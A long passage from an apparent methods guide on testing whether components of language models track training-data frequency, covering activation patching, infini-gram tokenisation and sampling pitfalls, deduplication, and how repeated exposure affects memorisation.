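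Activation patching includes those indirect effects, but the result depends on what replaces the original activation. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that using zeros, an average or an activation from another prompt can give different answers, and even different circuits. Chen and colleagues use the average output of the other heads in the same layer. When the replacement comes from another prompt, the researcher has to include that prompt's counts in the prediction. For example, if the original prompt contains "San" and the other contains "Los", the expected effect on "Francisco" depends on how often "Francisco" follows each of them.

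Faithfulness is the natural measure for a claim about a whole circuit. Researchers compare the circuit's output with the full model's, using either the difference between two scores or the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that were rejected during the search for the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit evaluated this way might seem to work equally well on rare and common tokens because so much of the model is still running.

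An average faithfulness score can also hide failures on individual prompts, so a test based on counts needs a separate score for each prompt or small group of prompts. A high score can also be trivial, as Merullo and colleagues noticed when their linear maps could look faithful at early checkpoints because the model was predicting the same token for almost everything. They preferred causality, the share of cases in which editing the subject's representation changed the predicted object to the intended one.

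### Rival explanations

The simplest way to rule out a rival explanation is to match the items being compared. Comparing continuations with equal unigram counts rules out overall token frequency, and comparing words with the same number of letters and tokens rules out length. It also makes sense to compare names with names and lowercase words with lowercase words, because capitalised words differ from lowercase ones in much more than frequency.

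Capitalisation also affects the count. *Who Put the I in AI?* adds the counts for the capitalised and lowercase forms of each phrase, which is sensible for a claim about what people write. A claim about a component that reads individual tokens may need separate counts, because "The" and "the" are different tokens.

Model confidence is harder to control for, because a component might add more to the right answer whenever the model has high confidence in it, for whatever reason. Merullo and colleagues tested whether their linear maps predicted frequency better than confidence did. They trained a statistical model to predict how often an object such as "The Beatles" occurs in the corpus. The statistical model did little better than guessing the average when given only the language model's accuracy and the probability it assigned to the right answer. When they added measurements of the linear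 maps, about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. For subject–object pairs, however, the statistical model barely beat the average even with the full set of measurements.

Matching on confidence can also hide a real effect. If stored word pairs make a model confident, comparing only items with equal confidence removes part of their effect. It is best to report the result with and without this control.

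Topic alone can produce a strong correlation, and Nik Khah's study contains an example. It took 747 sentences from six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*, counted how often each one appears in the training text of OLMo 2 and of Pythia, and then ran each sentence through a 7B model from each family. If exposure matters, the model whose training text contains a sentence more often should predict it better. Style and length should largely cancel out because both models are given the same sentence.

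The correlation was −0.94 between novels, in the expected direction, but only −0.08 among sentences from the same novel. The between-novel correlation is based on six data points and may just mean that one family does better on Melville's prose than the other does. Nik Khah tested the within-novel correlation by shuffling the results within each novel 5,000 times, and about 1.6% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as strong.

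Word pairs have the same problem. "New York", "New Jersey" and "New Zealand" share a first word, so anything unusual about how a model represents "New" will affect all three. A researcher can group pairs by their first word and compare pairs within each group. Repeated answers cause a similar problem. Merullo and colleagues dropped a relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica.

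### Logarithms and zero counts

Counts in a large corpus range from zero to billions, so on an ordinary scale a few very common strings would dominate any correlation. Taking the logarithm of the counts solves this and also matches the units of the model's scores. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers often use ln(count + 1), as Nik Khah does.

Adding one to each count before taking the logarithm treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 3. That is a poor assumption for a component that supposedly stores word pairs, since the model can't have stored a pair that never appeared in its training data. Pairs with a count of zero should form their own group. If the first word never occurs, the conditional probability is undefined. Infini-gram returns −1 in this case, and a script that doesn't check for this value could average it in with the real probabilities.

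A zero may also mean that the query failed. Nik Khah begins every batch with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and discards the batch if the index returns zero for that phrase.

Some researchers create zero-count strings by changing a word in a real one. In Nik Khah's study, models gave the original sentence a higher probability than the altered version in at least 92% of pairs, and the original's tokens were typically about 1.5 times as probable. But for sentences with fewer than 1,000 copies, the gap didn't reliably grow with the number of copies. The original was apparently more probable because the author's word fitted better. A component that responds more strongly to real word pairs than to altered ones may also be responding to how well the words fit rather than to their count. Altered strings also need looking up, because two of the twelve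 altered versions of famous lines were already in the corpus.

### Checking the test itself

Many components might correlate somewhat with corpus counts, so a correlation means little without a comparison. The usual solution is to repeat the analysis on randomly chosen components of the same type, from the same layer and with outputs of similar size. The component in the claim should correlate with the counts much more strongly than these do. The number of available components limits how strong this evidence can be. In a layer with 32 attention heads, the chosen head can at best rank first, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

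A test that finds no effect should also be run on a case where the effect is known to exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorised list, depending on a cue. They confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two tasks, then showed that their circuit tests detected the difference. This makes it more convincing when the same tests find no difference between rare and common tokens.

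### A worked example

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain MLP block stores bigrams. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In the corpus, "copper" occurs 50,000 times, followed by "wire" 10,000 times and by "roof" 1,000 times, so the conditional probabilities are 0.20 and 0.02. The words "wire" and "roof" each occur 2 million times overall, and both are lowercase and four letters long, which rules out overall frequency, capitalization and length as rival explanations.

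If the block supplied all of the model's bigram knowledge, its contribution to the score for "wire" after "copper" should exceed its contribution to the score for "roof" by

ln(0.20 / 0.02) = ln 10 ≈ 2.3

The block might add only what the bigram tells us beyond each word's overall frequency, while another part of the model supplies the rest. The block's contribution would then follow ln[P(word | copper) / P(word)]. Because the two words have equal unigram counts, P(word) cancels and the predicted difference is still 2.3.

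One pair can't settle the matter. The researcher therefore adds a context in which the preference should reverse and one in which it should disappear, and averages over many prompts with different earlier text. Here are two possible outcomes:

| Preceding word | P("wire") | P("roof") | Predicted difference | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copper | 0.20 | 0.02 | +2.3 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
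| tin | 0.02 | 0.20 | −2.3 | −2.0 | +1.9 |
| strong | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | +0.1 | +2.0 |

Outcome A fits the claim, with differences about 0.9 times the predicted size. In outcome B, the block favours "wire" by about the same amount whatever word comes before "wire", so it can't be using the bigram. Both outcomes would look like a success if we tested only "copper".

A smaller fraction could also fit the claim, because several components may supply bigram information. If the block supplies half of it, the differences should be about +1.15, −1.15 and 0, and the fraction should be roughly the same for hundreds of other pairs. The researcher should set a minimum fraction in advance, say 0.2, because otherwise almost any positive relationship could count as confirmation.

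Several other results would count against the claim:

- The block favours "wire" just as strongly after "copper and the" as it does directly after "copper". It is then probably responding to the topic.
- Pairs that never occur in the corpus get as large a boost as common ones.
- Randomly chosen blocks follow the predicted differences equally well. With whole MLP blocks there is only one per layer, so the comparison would have to use blocks from neighbouring layers or random groups of neurons from the same block.

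If patching the block leaves the model's preference for "wire" unchanged, that is weaker evidence against the claim, because other components may compensate.

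## Tokenisation and query settings that change a count

An index that works correctly can still return the wrong count for testing a hypothesis. If the researcher in the last example searches infini-gram for "copper wire", the count excludes "Copper wire" at the start of a sentence and may include "copper wires", depending on how the tokeniser splits the plural. The researcher can't detect either problem from the count alone.

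### What counts as a match

Infini-gram converts a query into tokens and finds only that exact sequence of tokens. A query for "a" therefore counts the token for the word "a" but not the letter in "cat".

Nearly all the public indexes use Meta's Llama-2 tokeniser, which attaches the space before a word to the word's first token. As a result, "heart" after a space, "heart" straight after an opening bracket, and "Heart" are three different token sequences.

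Plurals are less predictable. Suppose the vocabulary has a single token for "dogs" but splits "yaks" into "yak" and "s". A search for "dog" then misses "dogs", while a search for "yak" also finds "yaks", because "yaks" starts with the token "yak". Common plurals are more likely to have their own token, so this can inflate the counts of rare words relative to common ones, which is a problem in a study of frequency.

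Copies of a longer string can differ in more ways. Nik Khah treats the count of a sentence as a lower bound, since a reprint with a curly quotation mark or a line break in another place is a different sequence. This is reasonable for whole sentences, but the yak example shows that the count of a single word can also be too high.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion after using infini-gram to estimate how common 6,048 academic papers were in two corpora. It searched for each paper's capitalised title together with its first author. Changes in the wording of the query made the counts unstable and incomplete, so the study concluded that they didn't reliably measure how prevalent a paper was. But references are especially hard to count, because a citation can abbreviate the author's name or write most of the title in lower case, and each choice produces different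 tokens. The result is a good reason to test several wordings, but it doesn't show that counts of short, stable phrases are equally unreliable.

### When the index and the model use different tokens

A circuit operates on the model's own tokens, which usually differ from those in the index. All the public OLMo 2 indexes use Llama-2's tokeniser, but the models use a larger vocabulary. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this vocabulary comes from cl100k, the tokeniser OpenAI developed for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The index of the Pile's training set also uses Llama-2 tokens, which don't match Pythia's.

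Chen and colleagues mention the difference between tokenisers as a limitation of their work on memorisation. They report that the Llama-2 token sequences tended to be shorter, with some sequences of 64 OLMo 2 tokens becoming 46 Llama-2 tokens. However, a sample of 13 million Dolma documents comes to 8.0 billion tokens with the first OLMo tokeniser and 9.2 billion with Llama-2's. The difference depends on the text, so a fixed conversion factor can't correct a count.

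For a phrase made of whole words, the mismatch between tokenisers often has little effect on the count. Both tokenisers can represent "copper wire", and the number of times it appears in the text doesn't depend on either. Liu and colleagues rely on this in OLMoTrace, which converts the model's response into Llama-2 tokens before searching and rejects matches that begin or end partway through a word.

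A query can return the wrong count when the claim is about a piece of a word. Suppose the model has a token "amus" that it uses in "hippopotamus". The token's unigram count is the number of times the model's tokeniser produced it, in any word. Typing "amus" into the index instead counts words that begin with the Llama-2 tokens that spell "amus".

Tokenisation can also make conditional probabilities misleading, because infini-gram's probability query returns the probability of a string's last *token* given everything before it. If "pygmy" occurs 100,000 times and "pygmy hippopotamus" 5,000 times, the probability of "hippopotamus" after "pygmy" is 0.05. But if the tokeniser splits "hippopotamus" into four pieces, the query returns the probability of the fourth piece after "pygmy" and the first three, which will be close to 1. To get the probability of the whole word, a researcher has to request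 the two counts separately and divide the count for "pygmy hippopotamus" by the count for "pygmy".

### Ways to get the intended count

**Token-ID queries.** Infini-gram has accepted lists of token IDs as well as strings since March 2024, according to its *CHANGELOG* (2024). Querying by token ID gives exact control over spaces. The Llama-2 tokeniser silently adds a space to the front of any string, so typing "heart" can't produce the spaceless version that follows a bracket, as in "(heart". *I blame the tokenizer* (2024), a blog post, describes how to avoid this by putting an emoji before the text, tokenising the result, and removing the first two tokens, which are the unwanted space and the emoji.

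The token IDs in a query have to come from the index's tokeniser. In Llama-2's vocabulary, the IDs 5613, 4086 and 9068 represent "natural language processing". The same IDs represent different text in Pythia's vocabulary, so sending Pythia's IDs to a Llama-2 index would return a plausible count for an unrelated string.

**Adding up spelling variants.** *Who Put the I in AI?* added up the counts for capitalised and lowercase forms, and for forms with straight and curly apostrophes. This needs no new software, but each kind of variation multiplies the number of queries, and the total still omits any variant nobody thought to include.

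Xu and colleagues' infini-gram mini searches by character, so a query for "amus" finds those four letters wherever they occur. This can inflate word counts, because a query for "cat" also matches "education". Adding a space on both sides excludes "education" but also excludes "cat," and "cat.", so a whole-word count needs a separate query for each punctuation mark that might follow. Searches are case-sensitive and slower than infini-gram's, and the infini-gram mini service doesn't support AND or OR queries or provide next-token probabilities.

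Character-level search covers about 95% of OLMo 2's main pretraining mix, because the DCLM-baseline index contains 4.34 trillion of the mix's 4.58 trillion Llama-2 tokens.

For claims about individual tokens, the cleanest solution is an index over the model's own tokens. Tokengrams, a free software package, builds a suffix array from a list of token numbers. Its documentation uses a version of the Pile already split into Pythia's tokens, in the order used for training. The package can count how often a string occurs and how often each token follows it.

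The token files alone take about 600 GB, at two bytes for each of roughly 300 billion tokens. According to the documentation, many systems crash when handling a single table of around 40 billion tokens, so the Pile needs several shards. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) describes an earlier index over Pythia's tokens that was far more demanding to build, with each of its 30 shards taking 327 GB of memory.

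Infini-gram's own indexing program won't work for OLMo 2 without major changes, because it stores each token in two bytes, which is too few for the roughly 100,000 entries in cl100k. Tokengrams accepts four-byte tokens, but indexing several trillion of them would be a large project.

Testing a claim about only single tokens doesn't require an index. Bayat Makou and colleagues made one pass over Pythia's tokenised corpus and counted how often each token ID occurred, with separate counts for a word with and without a preceding space. Of the 50,277 entries in the vocabulary, 50,063 occurred at least once, and the other 214 never appeared in the training data.

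Another option is to restate the hypothesis in terms of words instead of tokens. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models with different tokenisers, so it calculated probabilities for sequences of one to five words. This works well for a model's overall predictions, but less well for a component that acts on one piece of a word, because the component's effect on the whole word may depend on what other components do with the remaining pieces.

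### How one study combined variants

*Counting Clues* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which needed counts that ignored capitals and spacing, tested whether simple co-occurrence counts could answer medical exam questions. For each question, GPT-4o listed five symptoms or other clinical details, and infini-gram counted how often each one appeared near each possible diagnosis. A formula scored the diagnoses from these counts, and the highest-scoring one was taken as the answer. With counts from Dolma, this method answered 46.7% of 719 five-option questions correctly, against 44.1% for an OLMo model trained on that corpus. Both were right on 24.8% of the questions, not much above the 20.6% expected if their correct answers were independent, so their similar accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses these statistics.

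For most terms, they joined four variants with OR: lowercase and with a capital first letter, each with and without a leading space. Infini-gram allowed at most four variants in an OR group, so a term with unusual capitals needed more than one group. When searching for a single term, they added the groups' counts.

Co-occurrences need more care, because one passage can contain variants from both groups and simple addition would count it twice. Jia and colleagues used inclusion–exclusion, which subtracts the overlap. If A₁ and A₂ are the two groups and B is the other term, then

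count((A₁ or A₂) and B) = count(A₁ and B) + count(A₂ and B) − count(A₁ and A₂ and B)

With invented counts of 900, 150 and 50, the result is 900 + 150 − 50 = 1,000. When both terms need two groups, the full calculation takes nine queries. The formula is exact for sets, such as the set of documents that contain a term. Infini-gram counts nearby matches instead, so the result could be slightly off. If the individual counts are estimates, their errors also accumulate.

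The variants with a leading space may not have worked as the researchers intended. If the service tokenises text in the usual Llama-2 way, it already adds a space at the start, so a query that begins with a space becomes a search for two. It would then return a few double-spaced matches that the plain query had already found, and still miss the word where it directly follows a bracket or quotation mark. Token-ID queries would avoid this. The effect on their results is probably small, because most words follow a single space.

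### Limits on combined queries

The public service limits how much text infini-gram examines for the more complicated queries:

| Query | What the setting controls | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms joined by AND | Largest distance between neighbouring terms | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Terms joined by AND | Matches examined for each term before sampling starts | 50,000 | 500,000 |
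| Next-token distribution | Occurrences of the preceding text examined | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The distance setting can change a count substantially. Infini-gram's *Python Package* gives an example from the Pile's small validation set, in which "natural language processing" and "deep learning" occur together 6 times within 100 tokens and 14 times within 1,000. Even the maximum distance is too short to reproduce the co-occurrence counts of Merullo and colleagues, who accepted a pair anywhere in the same training sequence, which is usually 2,048 tokens or longer.

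Sampling causes larger errors. In the same validation set, "this" occurs 739,845 times, "that" occurs 1,866,317 times, and the exact number of co-occurrences is 480,107. Infini-gram estimates 982,128 with its default sample limit of 50,000, about twice the true value, and 430,527 with a limit of 500,000. Samples of 50,000 should contain hundreds of co-occurrences, so chance alone should cause an error of only a few per cent. The method may therefore also have a systematic bias for very common words, which averaging repeated queries wouldn't remove.

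### Why "birds AND oil" can return zero

Infini-gram's documentation warns that sampling can produce a count of zero for a pair of ordinary words and gives "birds AND oil" as an example. A corpus of trillions of tokens must contain plenty of text about oil spills and seabirds, so this zero is clearly wrong.

Some invented numbers show how it happens. Suppose that "oil" appears in 50 million documents, that 500 of these also mention a particular rare bird nearby, and that infini-gram examines 50,000 of the 50 million at random. The chance that it examines any given document is

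50,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.001

The expected number of co-occurrences in the sample is then 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. The sample contains none of them with probability

(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

A pair that occurs together 500 times has a 61% chance of getting an estimate of zero. In another 30% of cases, the sample contains one hit, which infini-gram would scale up to an estimate of 1,000. The remaining 9% give 2,000 or more, so the estimate is never 500, although it is right on average.

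Raising the limit to 500,000 increases the expected number of hits to 5 and cuts the chance of a zero count to 0.7%, but the estimate is still typically off by around 45%. The calculation also assumes that the bird's name is rare enough for infini-gram to examine all its matches. If both terms were equally common and the engine sampled each independently, the expected number of hits would fall to 0.0005 with the default settings, and the count would almost always be zero.

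A false zero does particular damage after a logarithm. Jia and colleagues' score for a diagnosis d with k clinical details x₁ to xₖ is

S = Σ ln(C(d, xᵢ) + 0.001) − (k − 1) ln(C(d) + 0.001)

where C is a count and the small constant prevents the logarithm of zero. Replacing a true count of 500 with zero lowers the score by 13.1. In their example about a patient with muscle weakness and double vision, only 10.7 points separate the best of the five diagnoses from the worst, so one such error could send the right answer to the bottom. They used the maximum sample of 500,000. The most common diagnosis in that example, multiple sclerosis, occurs about 1.6 million times, so the sample covers nearly a third of its matches and a false zero is unlikely unless the true count is very small or the symptom is also very common.

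A researcher can often avoid sampling by replacing a common word with a more specific phrase. *InfiniSearch* does something like this automatically when it looks for documents. It first counts the parts of a query, then adds terms until the combination has fewer than 40,000 matches. However, a more specific query answers a narrower question, and queries with more terms take longer.

The other option is to run infini-gram on a local copy of the index, where the only limit is the machine's computing power. At infini-gram's quoted transfer price of about 9 cents per gigabyte, downloading the 2.5 TiB Pile index costs around $250. The two index files for OLMo 2's main pretraining mix total almost 35 TiB and cost more than $3,000 to download. A project that depends on co-occurrences of common words will probably need to pay for the download.

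### Estimated next-token distributions

When a string occurs more than 1,000 times, infini-gram builds its list of next tokens from a sample of 1,000 occurrences, so the list can omit rare ones. A token that follows the string 0.05% of the time is expected to appear 0.5 times in the sample, so the chance of missing it is about 61%.

The documentation gives an extreme example with a sample of only ten. In the Pile's validation set, "natural language" occurs 257 times and is followed by "processing" 76 times, but the estimate from the sample is 96. Another token follows the phrase only once but gets an estimate of 32.

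With the maximum sample, the errors are smaller but still matter. In the worked example from the last section, "wire" follows "copper" with probability 0.20 and "roof" with probability 0.02. The standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is

√((1/0.20 + 1/0.02) / 1,000) ≈ 0.23

The predicted difference was 2.3, so the sampling error is about a tenth of it. For continuations ten times rarer, the error would be about three times as large. Using separate counts for "copper", "copper wire" and "copper roof" removes the sampling error, because infini-gram counts single strings exactly. The full distribution is more useful for finding continuations to test.

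### Occurrences and documents

Infini-gram counts occurrences, but some hypotheses concern the number of documents that contain a phrase. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) tried to estimate document counts from occurrence counts. For each phrase, it picked 100 random matches from DCLM-baseline and counted how many different documents they came from. It estimated document frequency as T × U/100, where T is the occurrence count and U is the number of different documents in the sample. Almost every match came from a different document, so the study concluded that each phrase occurred about once per document.

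This method can't detect repetition within documents in a large corpus. Suppose a phrase occurs 10 million times, ten times in each of a million documents. The chance that two random matches share a document is about 9 in 10 million. A sample of 100 matches contains 4,950 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that share a document is about 0.004. The 100 matches would almost certainly come from 100 different documents, and the estimated document frequency would be 10 million, ten times too high.

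A better method is to open each sampled document and count the phrase in it. If m is the number of occurrences in a document, then

document frequency ≈ T × average of 1/m over the sampled matches

In the example, m is always 10, so the estimate is 10 million × 0.1, or one million. The estimate requires reading each document in full, which is difficult on the public service for documents longer than 10,000 tokens.

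### A checklist for each count

1. Decide whether the hypothesis concerns characters, words or the model's own tokens, and choose an index that can count them.
2. Check the response for an "error" field before using anything else in it, and include a string that is known to be in the corpus in every batch.
3. Read the "tokens" field, which lists what infini-gram actually searched for. An unexpected split or a missing space will show up here.
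4. Write down the spelling variants before looking at the results, and report their separate counts as well as the total.
5. Count each term alone before joining it to another with AND. If one exceeds 50,000 matches, raise the limit. If one exceeds 500,000, use a more specific phrase or a local index.
6. Check the order of operations. Infini-gram applies OR before AND, the reverse of the usual convention, so "oil AND birds OR gulls" means oil together with either birds or gulls.
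7. Check the "approx" flag. "True" means that infini-gram estimated the answer from a sample, so a zero with this flag is missing data. "False" means only that the count is exact for the tokens and distance in the query. Both the 6 and the 14 in the "deep learning" example came back with "false".
8. Repeat co-occurrence counts with a different distance and see whether the ranking of the pairs changes.
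9. Save the index name, the token numbers, every setting and the date. Public indexes can disappear: in June 2024, infini-gram gave nine days' notice that it would retire its Dolma 1.6 index.

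## Duplicates, repeated data and what the model actually saw

A correct corpus count can still be the wrong number for testing a claim about a circuit. Infini-gram counts how often a string occurs in a stored copy of the corpus, but a model's weights depend on how often the string came up during training (the model's exposure). The two numbers differ when developers remove duplicates, repeat some sources, stop training partway through the corpus or add further training stages.

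### How much of a corpus is duplicated

Elazar and colleagues found that 139 million of the Pile's 211 million documents (66%) have at least one exact copy elsewhere in the corpus. Much of this duplication is deliberate, because the Pile's creators included some sources more than once to give them more weight. About half of the documents in RedPajama are duplicates.

These percentages are easy to misread. The Pile's 139 million duplicated documents form 64.6 million groups of identical texts, so keeping one document from each group would remove 74 million, or 35% of the corpus. The average group has just over two members, and the most copied document occurs about 3,800 times. RedPajama's most copied document, a template from an index of plant names, occurs about 214,000 times. A phrase from that template would look extremely common even though it comes from one text.

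WIMBD finds duplicates by comparing MD5 hashes of each document's text. Changing one character changes the hash, so the method misses two pages that differ only in their date. It also misses boilerplate, such as a login notice that appears on thousands of otherwise different pages. C4, another web corpus, has no exact duplicate documents, but Elazar and colleagues found many near-identical pages in it from a reverse phone lookup site, each with a different phone number. They found these pages because unusually many documents had exactly the same length.

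Duplication also varies between corpora. For the sentences from novels that Nik Khah looked up, counts in OLMo 2's corpus and the Pile had a rank correlation of only 0.15. A sentence with many copies in one corpus may have few in the other, which is another reason not to use a substitute corpus.

### Which copies belong in the exposure count

A copy counts towards exposure if the model trained on it. GPT-J and the standard Pythia models trained on the Pile with its repeated sources, so those copies belong in the count. The deduplicated Pythia models trained on a version without those copies, so counts from the public index of the full Pile are too high for them, especially for phrases found mainly in the repeated sources.

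The deduplicated Pile still contains many repeated passages. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated how often passages occur in it, using a sample of about 10 million sequences. Passages that models had memorised had a median frequency of between 9 and 40 per million sequences, with lower medians for larger models. Even 9 per million means about 90 matches in the sample. It would therefore be badly wrong to assume that the strings a model is most likely to have memorised each occur only once in a deduplicated corpus.

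Some developers remove duplicates and then put repetition back. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 38.7 billion web documents. Exact hashing removed 67% of them, and a search for near-identical documents removed 23% of the rest. A third step deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy of each, and cut the remaining text by 14%. The developers then chose how much of each source to use in the final training mix:

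| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Average number of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineMath (maths web pages) | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.7 |

This multiplier depends on the source, so it can change correlations with log counts, whereas a constant multiplier would not. If a researcher counted strings in the available text instead of the mix, they would undercount a maths phrase by a factor of 6.6 relative to a Wikipedia phrase. That is 1.9 on a natural-log scale, almost as large as the predicted difference of 2.3 between "wire" and "roof" in the earlier example.

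With other corpora, the developer decides how often to repeat each document in training. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese web pages, keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates and stores a weight based on the size of the group. A developer who uses the weights will train on some documents several times, but an index of the stored text will count each one once.

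### Repeated passes and later stages

If the number of passes over each source is known, exposure is approximately

exposure ≈ Σ (count in source × passes over source)

where the sum runs over all the sources. A partial pass counts as a fraction. OLMo 3 7B made one full pass over its mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, while the 32B model stopped at 5.5 trillion, or 93% of the mix. If the data was well shuffled, a string with 1,000 copies came up about 930 times in the 32B model's pretraining. A string with a single copy had a 7% chance of never coming up at all.

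The deduplicated Pythia models trained on about as many tokens as the standard models but from a smaller corpus, so they made roughly one and a half passes over it.

For OLMo 2, the index returns the same count whichever model the researcher is studying, but exposure differs between them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives these figures for a pretraining corpus of 3.9 trillion tokens:

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Passes over the corpus | Mid-training runs |
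|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.9 trillion | 1.0 | Three of 50 billion tokens |
| 13B | 5 trillion | 1.3 | Three of 100 billion, one of 300 billion |
| 32B | 6.06 trillion | 1.6 | Three of 100 billion, one of 300 billion |

Mid-training is a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality text. The developers ran it several times from the same pretrained model and averaged the resulting weights, so the final model doesn't have a single training history. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists how much of each source went into each run. The maths data appears once in the sample of 50 billion tokens, twice in the 100 billion sample and four times in the 300 billion sample. The 13B model averages three runs that made two passes over the maths data and one that made four. A total of ten passes would overstate the exposure of every run, so it is better to report a range of two to four passes.

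The index behind OLMoTrace includes mid-training and post-training data, but Liu and colleagues left out any mid-training source that already appeared in the pretraining data. The omitted sources are selected web pages, academic papers and Wikipedia, which make up about 97% of the pool from which the mid-training samples came. Omitting them makes sense for OLMoTrace, which needs only one copy of a passage to find a match. But the index undercounts exposure, because a Wikipedia sentence gets no extra count when the model trains on it again in mid-training. This mostly affects text that the developers considered good enough to repeat.

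Matches in the fine-tuning data should also be counted separately from matches in the pretraining data, because a combined count would hide their different effects. In experiments with Pythia-1.4B, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that a passage's overlap with the Pile, the model's pretraining corpus, affected how the model learned it during fine-tuning. Whether the model memorised the passage depended on how often its 8-grams occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data.

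### Counting in the training sequences

The most direct way to measure exposure is to search the batches of text the model trained on. OLMo's tools can rebuild these batches in order, and Merullo and colleagues wrote a program called Batch Search to count terms in them. It records the position of every match and counts a co-occurrence whenever two terms fall in the same training sequence. They used it to search 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms, which took a day.

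Because Batch Search goes through the data in training order, it can give a separate count for each checkpoint. Merullo and colleagues used eight checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, to test whether linear representations of facts follow co-occurrence counts. By the first checkpoint, the model had trained on only about 2% of the text, so a pair with 2,000 co-occurrences in the full run would have appeared about 40 times. Using the full-run counts would barely affect a correlation within that checkpoint, because it would inflate all the counts by a similar factor. But it would invalidate comparisons between checkpoints and estimates of how many exposures a representation needs.

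"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" compares Batch Search's counts for the final checkpoint with those from WIMBD, which counts documents that contain both terms. The correlation was 0.99 and the slope was 0.94, so Batch Search found about 94 co-occurrences for every 100 in WIMBD. The paper attributes the difference to long documents. Training cuts text into fixed-length sequences, so "France" at the start of a long article and "Paris" near the end may fall into different sequences. In that case the model never processes the two names together, but WIMBD still counts them as a pair.

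Two other differences have the opposite effect, raising Batch Search's count relative to WIMBD's. If both names appear in each of five sequences from one article, Batch Search counts five co-occurrences and WIMBD counts one. A sequence can also contain the end of one document and the beginning of another, so two names can share a sequence without sharing a document. The slope suggests that these effects are smaller on average, but they may be larger for some pairs.

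A correlation of 0.99 is also easier to get when counts range from a handful to many thousands. WIMBD is probably good enough for comparing relations whose counts differ tenfold. It is less reliable for individual rare pairs, whose counts could be off by a factor of two without noticeably changing the overall correlation.

### How repetition affects a model

Sentences with many copies tend to be famous, so it is hard to separate the effect of repetition from that of fame in ordinary corpus data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by adding book passages, biographies and test questions to the training data and randomly assigning each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without the added texts.

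More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger models memorised text after fewer copies. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in the larger corpus. So when researchers compare models trained on corpora of different sizes, they should report occurrences per billion tokens as well as the raw count.

Timing also mattered. The final 1B model hadn't memorised the copies when they all came in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Two strings with equal exposure can therefore be memorised to quite different degrees, and the late repeats missing from the OLMo 2 index may have a disproportionate effect. There is no accepted formula for weighting exposures by date. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes the timing of memorisation in duplicated data as underexplored.

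These results seem to conflict with Nik Khah's. He tried to identify sentences from OLMo 2's corpus by how well the 1B model predicted them, and scored the method on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999, and the error ranges overlapped. In Hubble, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted Wikipedia passages measurably better when its training data contained only four copies of them.

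Corpus size may explain part of the difference, since four copies in 100 billion tokens is the same rate as 156 copies in OLMo 2's 3.9 trillion. Hubble's random insertion also makes small effects easier to detect, because the texts with and without copies are otherwise alike. Nik Khah's flat result is therefore weak evidence that a few hundred copies have no effect, but it suggests that such an effect would be hard to find with corpus counts alone.

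It is also unclear how fast memorisation rises with the number of copies. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from prompts, cites earlier work in which memorisation rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* cites another study in which it rose faster than the number of copies. The two studies may have measured memorisation differently. A rank correlation is safer here because it assumes only that more copies lead to more memorisation. *Merlin* also cites an estimate that a near-duplicate adds about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, so counting only exact copies can miss a good deal of relevant exposure.

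Repetition can also affect parts of a model unrelated to the repeated text. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied the number of repeats. Intermediate numbers of repeats did the most harm to predictions on new text. For a 344-million-parameter model, the worst case was about 155 repeats, which did as much harm as wasting a third of the training compute. They also cite a 2022 study by Hernandez and colleagues that linked repeated data to damaged induction heads.

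Deduplication changes how often many strings appear at once, which complicates any comparison between the standard and deduplicated Pythia models. If a component is weaker in one of them, the cause may be the change in how often a particular string appeared, or the effect of thousands of other duplicates on the model as a whole.

### A thousand copies or a thousand sentences

Suppose "copper roof" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus, 900 of them in copies of the same web page. After enough copies, the model can predict "roof" from the earlier text of the page. Its error is then small, so further copies hardly change its weights. The copies also do little to train the model to connect "roof" with "copper" in particular. If the phrase occurred in 1,000 different sentences instead, "copper" might be the only useful context they shared.

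If this is right, a component that stores bigrams should follow the number of distinct contexts more closely than the occurrence count, while one that stores the page itself should follow the number of copies. Neither prediction has been established, but experiments on whole models show that varied and repeated text have different effects.

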